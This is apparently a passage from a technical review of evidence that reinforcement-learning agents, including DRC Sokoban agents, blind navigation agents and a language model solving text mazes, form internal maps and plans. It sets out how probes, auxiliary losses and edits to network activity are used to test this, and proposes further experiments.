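DRC's architecture fits Sokoban closely. Each square of the board is 8 by 8 pixels in the input image, and the first layers shrink the image by a factor of eight, so each cell in the memory's grid corresponds to one square. The kernels reach one square in every direction, which is also how far a push moves a box.

Using the same kernels across the whole board also suits the game, because its rules are the same everywhere. Once the network has learned how a pushed box moves in one part of the board, it can apply this to the rest, whereas an ordinary LSTM has to learn it separately for each square.

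This greatly reduces the number of weights. Each DRC layer has a memory state of 3,200 numbers, 32 for each square of a 10 by 10 board. The network needs about 37,000 weights (3 × 3 × 32 × 128) to carry that state into the next update. An ordinary LSTM layer with the same amount of memory would need about 41 million (4 × 3,200 × 3,200).

Guez and colleagues compared DRC with six other networks on ordinary Sokoban levels:

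| Network | Design | Weights (millions) | New levels solved after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Grid-shaped memory | 2.0 | 99% |
| ResNet | Many grid-shaped layers, no memory | 52.6 | 96% |
| CNN | Fewer grid-shaped layers, no memory | 2.1 | 92% |
| I2A | Learned model of the game, used to simulate moves | 7.8 | 84% |
| LSTM | Ordinary memory with no spatial layout | 2.2 | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a search tree | 3.3 | 57% |
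| VIN | Layers that imitate a planning algorithm | 0.06 | 56% |

The networks with the most structure for planning did badly, so a built-in planner doesn't explain DRC's success. But a grid structure seems to matter a lot. The CNN has no memory and about as many weights as the LSTM, yet the share of levels it solved was 18 percentage points higher. Guez and colleagues conclude that recurrence alone was not enough.

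Built-in structure helps most when it fits the task. In a game simpler than Sokoban, where the agent must get past obstacles on a 32 by 32 grid, VIN solved 80% of levels after a million training steps, while DRC solved 30%. After 10 million steps, DRC solved 99% and VIN 97%. VIN's built-in algorithm suits a game where only the agent moves, but it probably suits Sokoban less well because the boxes move too.

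The comparison put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Guez and colleagues gave its layers only 200 units each and compressed the picture from 3,200 numbers to 200 before passing it to the LSTM. The network may have failed because it had too little information or memory, not because its memory had no layout. In the test where DRC improved with extra thinking time and the LSTM didn't, they used a smaller LSTM with one layer and one round. They also didn't look inside the LSTM for a plan.

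DRC did clearly better than the LSTM on two of five Atari video games and about as well on the other three, when the LSTM received the full picture. A grid-shaped memory therefore does not always help, even in games played on a screen.

The later evidence for plans inside Sokoban agents comes from DRC-family networks. Bush and colleagues examined a one-layer version that runs nine times before each move, and found that it too stores future moves square by square and improves them over time. So planning doesn't depend on having three layers. But this version has the same grid-shaped memory, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC extends its routes through the kernels that link neighbouring squares. Their explanation would not apply to a network without that layout.

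Researchers could test how much the layout matters by moving every square of the picture to a random place, using the same scrambling for every level, and training a new DRC on the result. The game and the number of weights would stay the same, but neighbouring squares on the board would no longer be neighbours in the memory. If the network still learned to plan, the match between memory and board would not be essential. If it failed, researchers could next try an LSTM with more memory and an uncompressed picture.

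### Extra training targets

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that planning-like behaviour can arise "purely through emergent dynamics", but they added an auxiliary loss to the reward in some of their training. It was the average of

‖p̂ − p‖²

where p is the agent's true position relative to its start and p̂ is the position that the network reports. Unlike the blind agents, the foraging agents never received their position as an input. They had to work it out, but training showed them the right answer.

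Without this loss, the agent performed worse in large worlds but not in small ones, and probes could no longer read its position. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude from this that reward alone didn't teach the network to encode the agent's position, and that the network must encode it for the agent to get around a large world.

Yet they also report that the agents moved in much the same way without the loss. The network may have encoded position in a more complicated form that the linear probes missed, or the agents may have used landmarks instead. The loss also provides no information about where the food is. Even if it taught the agents to track their position, the network still had to learn from reward how to remember food patches and return to them.

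Janny and colleagues also used an auxiliary loss. The robot receives the goal's position relative to where it started, but steering requires the goal's position relative to the robot's body. They trained the network to output this second position, using the correct answer from the simulator. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary recurrent networks are bad at this kind of conversion. Some of what a probe can read about the robot's future path may therefore be there because Janny and colleagues trained the network to represent the goal's direction. They report no results without the loss, so its effect is unknown.

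An auxiliary loss doesn't guarantee a map. Dhiman's maze agents had two such losses and still showed no sign of one.

The same question affects claims that artificial networks develop grid cells. Wijmans and colleagues recount that Banino and colleagues (2018), like other groups, found grid-like units by training a network to track its position. Banino's group then gave the result to a navigation agent, which navigated better with it. Those units emerged from training to track position, not from reward for reaching goals. Researchers also disagree about whether the need to track position is enough to produce such units or they depend on details such as the form in which the network must report its position.

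### What is left of each result

| Result | Structure that did part of the job | What the network learned from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agents (Wijmans and colleagues) | Exact position and heading | To detect walls and store a layout that another agent can use |
| Navigation with noise (Partsey and colleagues) | Exact position in training, separately learned estimates in tests | To find efficient routes despite the noise |
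| Real robot (Janny and colleagues) | Two position estimates, training to report the goal's direction | To control a fast robot and avoid some areas it has already explored |
| Foraging agents (Simmons-Edler and colleagues) | Training to report position, constant compass directions | To return to food patches that are out of sight |
| Sokoban agents (Guez and colleagues) | A memory and kernels that match the board | To extend routes for boxes, drop bad ones and choose among the rest |

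In all four navigation results, designers supplied the agent's position as an input, a training target or both. Li and Liu's maze agent is an exception, but its maze was only 10 squares wide and the agent never had to turn. There is little evidence that reward alone can teach an agent both to map a large building and to track its own position there.

Supplying the agents' position weakens the argument that maps are the natural solution to navigation. The blind agents show that an ordinary recurrent network can learn to store a useful layout if it always receives its position. That is still a substantial result, because the position readings don't include walls or doors, and the untrained network produced nothing useful from the same readings. But animals had to evolve ways to track their position and to remember places, and the experiment tests only the memory for places.

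The structure supplied by the designers weakens the planning result less. A grid makes it easy to spread information from square to square, but it doesn't determine which routes are worth extending or when to give one up. The network learned that from reward. The architecture does limit how far the result generalises, because few problems outside board games match the layout of the network's memory so well.

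The theorems by Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can do, regardless of how it came to do it. They therefore still hold when designers supply some of the structure, but they can't show how much of an agent's world model came from its designers.

For maps, the most useful experiment would be to remove the designers' aids one at a time. Researchers could give blind agents only their latest movement instead of the running total, then add noise to that reading, and then replace the progress reward with a bonus for arriving. After each change, they could repeat the memory transplant, giving the second agent the usual exact readings so that the test covered only the first agent's memory. If the transplant still helped with all the aids gone, the claim that maps emerge from reward for reaching goals would be far stronger. If it stopped helping after one of the changes, the researchers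 would know which aid the map had depended on.

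## How to tell a map or plan in use from information that can merely be read out

Removing the designers' aids would show where an agent's map came from, but not whether the agent uses it. A network can contain information that never affects its behavior, and a powerful probe can make a network appear to contain more information than it does. It helps to sort the evidence into four grades.

| Grade | What researchers show | What could still be wrong |
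|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe predicts the quantity from the network's activity | The probe may work the quantity out itself, or find it in the inputs |
| Learned | The same kind of probe does worse on the raw inputs, or on an untrained network | The trained network may store the information without using it |
| Used | Changing the stored information changes behaviour as predicted | The information may be a fixed route or habit |
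| Flexible | The agent also acts correctly after a change it has not practised | A different change might defeat it |

Flexible behaviour is weak evidence of a map or plan without the other three kinds of evidence, because a simple rule can produce it. For example, Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant took new shortcuts without a map.

### When the probe does the work

A probe large enough to solve Sokoban puzzles could predict a good player's moves from any network that merely passed along the picture of the board. To avoid this, Bush and colleagues used probes with as few as 160 weights and compared them with probes that read the raw board. Wijmans and colleagues used a much larger decoder for floor plans. Its first two layers alone have about 3.9 million weights (3,072 × 512 + 512 × 4,608), enough to learn a lot about how houses are laid out.

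Some quantities can only be read out with a large probe, and other precautions can then help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that moved through small mazes described in text. The model wasn't trained only to reach goals, but the researchers also had to find out whether a plan was in the network or in the probe.

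Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the network's internal activity. Decoders often produce a sequence one item at a time, using each item to help predict the next. Such a decoder could get one "up" from the network and then add "up, up, up" just because paths through a maze often go straight. So they made theirs predict all ten moves at once, which kept it from using one predicted move to guess the next.

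A decoder like this could still read the positions of the agent and the goal and work out a route between them. To test this, the researchers compared decoders with one, two and four layers. They reasoned that if the decoder were working out the route itself, the four-layer one should consistently do best, but the two-layer one did best overall. Before the model had reasoned about its move, the two-layer decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline, since a decoder that always predicted the agent would go straight would probably beat it too.

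The study also shows that a probe can be too weak. To recover a map, the researchers trained probes to predict what was in a cell from the model's activity and the cell's coordinates. In 11 by 11 mazes, a probe with a hidden layer was right for 75.7% of cells and a linear probe for 39.1%. They concluded that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. But a linear probe adds separate contributions from the activity and the coordinates, so it must rank the cells in the same order in every maze. It could not have located the goal even if the model had stored the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible way.

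Preliminary tests of whether the model uses this information gave mixed results. The researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's behaviour didn't change when they did this in a single layer, at the kind of position in the text where the probes had read the map. It changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text describing the maze or just before the model gave its move. Replacing every layer at the description is close to showing the model a different maze, so the change in behaviour there is only weak evidence that the model uses the decoded map.

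### A definition that includes the checks

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn several of these checks into a definition. They divide a network into two parts. The first part, f₁, turns the input into internal activity, and the second, f₂, turns that activity into the output. The function α stands for the senses, which turn a state of the world w into the network's input. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, for which

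g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

holds at least approximately. For the blind agents, w is the house with the agent's trip through it, α(w) is the series of sensor readings, f₁ produces the 3,072 numbers in memory, and φ(w) is the true floor plan. The probe g must get the same floor plan from the memory that someone could draw by looking at the house. Both functions have to be simple, because otherwise almost any network would qualify.

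They add three conditions:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can get it straight from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function can get it from the output. A probe that finds the agent's next move has found only what the network is about to output.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. To check this, researchers can change the model and see whether that aspect changes as predicted.

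The first condition matters because inputs often contain more information than they seem to. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens that the state of a whole system can usually be reconstructed from a long enough series of readings of one quantity. Similarly, a blind agent's positions and actions together record every collision. An untrained LSTM mixes such inputs into its memory, where a probe may find them. When it is hard to compare probes on inputs with probes on activity, Li and colleagues suggest using a random network as a control.

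Li and colleagues' definition covers only the present state of the world, not the effects of actions, so it requires less than the definition by Richens and colleagues in that respect. But it is stricter about how a system produces its answers. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy Richens and colleagues, whereas Li and colleagues don't think correct answers are enough. Their example is a program that predicts every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, which they say it would be unhelpful to call a model of the game.

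### Three agents in one small maze

Information that an agent has learned and uses may still not be a map it can plan with. For example, an agent could start at S in a maze of five cells in a ring, in the order S, L, G, K, R and back to S. It gets a reward of 1 at G, where the trip ends. Going left through L takes two steps, and going right through R and K takes three. With a discount of 0.9 per step, left is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and right is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

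The first agent stores only these action values. It knows that left is worth 0.81 at S, but not why.

The second agent uses a successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each cell, it stores how often it expects to visit every other cell if it follows its usual policy, with later visits counting less:

M = (I − γT)⁻¹ = I + γT + γ²T² + …

T contains the probabilities of moving from each cell to each other cell under that policy, and I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit the agent is making now. The agent stores rewards separately, in a list r, and multiplies the two to get the value of each cell:

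V = Mr

The rows of M for the two cells next to S are:

| Starting from | S | L | G | K | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With the reward at G, cell L is worth 0.9 and cell R is worth 0.81. Each is one step from S, so moving left is again worth 0.81 and moving right is worth 0.73.

The third agent is a planner. It stores which cells connect, imagines walking each way, and compares the results.

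All three go left, so we can't tell them apart by their ordinary behaviour. Suppose they find out about a change without practising the trip from S. In one test the reward moves to K, and in the other it stays at G but a wall goes up between L and G. The table shows the value each agent assigns to going left and to going right.

| Situation | Stored action values | Successor representation | Planner |
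|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 0.81 and 0.73: left | 0.81 and 0.73: left | 0.81 and 0.73: left |
| Reward moves to K | 0.81 and 0.73: left, toward the old reward | 0 and 0.81: right | 0.73 and 0.81: right |
| Wall between L and G | 0.81 and 0.73: left, into the dead end | 0.81 and 0.73: left, into the dead end | 0.59 and 0.73: right |

The second agent handles the moved reward by changing one number in r. It can't handle the wall because M summarises trips through the old maze. It could fix M by removing the blocked move from T and recalculating, but an agent that did this before acting would be doing much of what the planner does. The second agent can also fail when the reward moves. If the reward moves to R and the agent starts at L, both directions look worthless because its usual policy never leads to R from either cell next to L.

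Psychologists have long tested animals with a version of the moved reward. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard experiment, in which an animal learns to press two levers for two flavours of food. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and watches which lever the animal presses when neither delivers food. An animal relying on stored action values would press both as before. But an animal using a successor representation would pass this test without planning, so a blocked corridor is better evidence of planning.

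Probe results can also be misleading when an agent uses a successor representation. Rearranging the formula gives T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, so anyone who can read M can recover T. If the agent learned M by wandering at random, T includes every connection in the maze, and someone could draw a perfect map from it even though the agent still walks into the dead end. Editing M would also change the agent's route, so the map would count as readable, learned and used.

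### A network that behaved as if it planned

An experiment by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) raises the same difficulty for recurrent networks. They trained an LSTM on series of related tasks by a model-free method, giving it its previous action and reward as inputs. They then fixed its weights, and it could still learn new tasks. For example, when given two options that gave reward at unknown rates, it tried both and gradually settled on the better one. Since the weights couldn't change, the learning had to happen in the network's activity. Model-free training had therefore produced a second learning procedure inside the network that could work differently from the first.

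One of the tasks was the two-step task, which psychologists use to distinguish model-based from model-free choices. In the original version, option A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, while option B does the reverse. Each state gives a reward with a probability that drifts over time. The most informative trials are those where someone chooses A, lands in b, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner then becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A led to a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to b, where the reward was. Wang and colleagues' network behaved like the model-based learner.

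Akam and colleagues had already shown that other strategies can produce this pattern. They simulated an agent with four habits:

| How the last trial ended | What the agent chooses next |
|---|---|
| Reward in a | A |
| No reward in a | B |
| Reward in b | B |
| No reward in b | A |

After choosing A, landing in b and winning, this agent switches to B, as a model-based learner would, but it learned its habits by model-free methods and doesn't predict anything. A closer analysis distinguishes the two, because this agent responds only to the last trial, while a model-based learner also takes earlier trials into account.

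Another of their agents is harder to distinguish from a model-based one. It uses the evidence from all the trials so far to estimate whether a or b is currently better, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if a is better and B if b is better. Akam and colleagues call this a latent-state strategy. In a simplified version of the task, where the options differed more, it earned about as much as model-based learning and looked very similar in the usual statistics. They could still tell the two apart by checking which strategy better predicted the full series of choices.

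In the simplified task, even an ordinary model-free learner could look model-based. It tends to repeat actions it has strong evidence for, and these are usually the right ones. Right choices also lead more often to a reward in the expected state. So when the learner repeats a choice after such a reward, it can look like it is responding to the transition, even if it ignored the transition. Akam and colleagues found that this false signal disappeared when they controlled for whether each choice was right.

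The original task also gives little reason to plan. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the model-based learner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free one on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning does not improve accuracy in that task. In the simplified task, the model-based learner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free one on 59.4%.

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task. The model-based and latent-state strategies both fitted the networks' choices well overall, but only the latent-state strategy matched them trial by trial, and the networks came closer to it with more training. Ji-An and Mattar didn't test Wang and colleagues' own network, but their finding makes it doubtful that that network was planning. It may have learned to estimate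 a hidden fact and respond to it by habit.

One remedy is to change which states the actions lead to, the two-step task's equivalent of blocking a corridor. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the transitions sometimes reverse, so that action A starts leading mostly to state b. Winning in state a then no longer means that A is the right choice.

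Even this may not be enough if the network was trained on many reversals, because it could treat the current direction of the transitions as a second hidden fact and learn a fixed response to each of the four combinations. A reversal, or a new wall in a maze, is therefore a strong test only if the network wasn't trained on such changes.

### An agent equipped to plan

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, tested planning more directly, in an agent they had equipped to plan. The agent has to find a hidden goal in a 4 by 4 maze. Each time it reaches the goal, it earns a reward, starts again from a random cell and has to find its way back. The walls and the goal's location change every 20 seconds.

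Each move takes 0.4 seconds. The agent can instead spend 0.12 seconds on a rollout, an imagined walk of up to eight moves. Its policy supplies the moves, and a world model predicts where they lead. The network then receives the imagined moves and a prediction of whether they reached the goal.

Jensen and colleagues built the rollout procedure into the agent. They trained the world model by prediction and let the agent see its own position and the walls. The network had to learn from reward when to use rollouts and how to respond to them.

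After training, the agent chose a rollout about 30% of the time, mostly when it was far from the goal or had just started a trip. The 94 people who tried the same kind of maze also thought longest at those points. The agent earned less reward when the researchers forbade rollouts, and also when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing.

A further control separates planning from having more time to compute. The researchers forced the agent to perform rollouts before a trip, and the more it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer steps it then needed. When they let the rollouts run but withheld the results from the network, the benefit was much smaller, so the agent was using the rollouts' results. A rollout that reached the goal made the agent more likely to take the rollout's first step in reality, and one that failed made it less likely.

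This agent forms possible futures, evaluates them and acts on the result, so it plans. But the experiment shows only that reward can teach a network to use planning machinery, not whether reward can create it. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, with a recurrent network that learns which computations to perform in simple choice tasks.

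### Grading the main findings

| Finding | Readable | Learned | Used | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in the blind agents' memory | Yes | Compared only with guessing | Not tested | Not tested |
| Floor plan in the blind agents' memory | Roughly | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Transplanted memory | Contents unknown | Yes | Yes, but by a second agent trained to use it | Partly |
| Nearby floor in the real robot's memory | Yes | No comparison reported | Tested only by clearing the whole memory | Not tested |
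| Route in Li and Liu's maze agent | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not tested |
| Plans in the Sokoban agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |

Models extracted from an agent's choices or values don't fit easily into this table, because in most cases researchers didn't examine the agent's internal activity.

The Sokoban agent has the best evidence in every column. Its plans adjusted when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, and it formed plans on boards with extra boxes and targets, though Bush and colleagues had not trained it on any of these changes. When the walls changed, its memory still held the old plan, and the researchers could watch a new one replace it. This is evidence that the agent revised its plan rather than treating the altered board as a new level, which it could in principle have done because it could see the new walls. The main evidence against flexibility is that such agents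 do badly on larger boards.

Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a network with grid-shaped layers but no memory, and in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The strongest evidence for maps comes from two experiments, but both are incomplete. The memory that Li and Liu copied might contain only a route, and the memory transplant tested a second agent, not the one that formed the memory. The blind agents fail without their own memories, but nobody has shown that they use the part from which a decoder can reconstruct a floor plan.

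### A map or a tidied route?

The transplant might also have passed on a route with the detours removed. Wijmans and colleagues think that forgotten detours explain part of the second agent's success. The trips where they marked excursions by hand averaged almost 8 metres of needless looping. If the shortest route is 16 metres, a route 50% longer wastes about the same distance. Leaving out the loops could therefore account for much of the improvement.

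The second agent's success on the return journey makes it unlikely that its memory held only a list of turns. The memory could instead have held a trail of places stored as coordinates, which the agent could follow in either direction because it always knew its own position.

The new shortcuts are harder to explain by a trail, but an agent that aimed for a point further along the trail would also cut corners. Wijmans and colleagues don't report how far a second agent with an empty memory strayed from the old path.

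The decoded floor plan isn't conclusive either. Every place the first agent visited was open floor, so a decoder could produce a rough plan from the agent's path and the usual shapes of houses. The plan decoded from the untrained network may be much worse only because that network stored the path badly.

A trail of places with coordinates counts as a modest map by the definition used here, since it supports the return trip and some shortcuts. But it would cover only a strip of the house. In every test, the second agent travelled between the two ends of the first agent's trip, so it never needed information about anywhere else.

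Two further tests could show what the memory contains beyond the first agent's path. Researchers could give the second agent that path as a list of coordinates, with the loops removed, and train it to use the list. If it did as well with the list as with the transplanted memory, the path alone would be enough to explain the memory's benefit. Researchers could also send the second agent to a side room that the first had explored and left. If the memory holds only the shortened path, it should help little there.

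### Blocking a route and editing a wall

The maze example suggests another test for the transplant. Researchers could lead a blind agent along two different routes between the same rooms, then copy its memory into a second agent and put a wall across the shorter route. After discovering the wall by bumping into it, the second agent should turn back and take the other route if it has a map, or follow walls until it finds a way round if it has only a preferred route. For comparison, other agents would receive memories from agents that had walked only the shorter route. None of the agents should have practised with walls that appear between trips.

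Researchers could test whether the first agent uses its own map by adding a false wall to its memory. They could search for a small change to the 3,072 numbers in that memory that makes the decoder draw a wall across an open doorway, then let the agent continue its trip. If the agent uses that part of the map, it should avoid the doorway even though nothing is blocking it. As controls, they could try a random change of the same size and a change that adds a wall somewhere irrelevant to the trip.

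A positive result would be much stronger evidence than any floor plan decoded so far. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because an edit can change the decoder's output without affecting the numbers that the agent relies on. Arghal and colleagues found that editing a network where a probe can read a map doesn't always change behaviour. Researchers would probably have to try many edits, or first work out how the network stores a wall.
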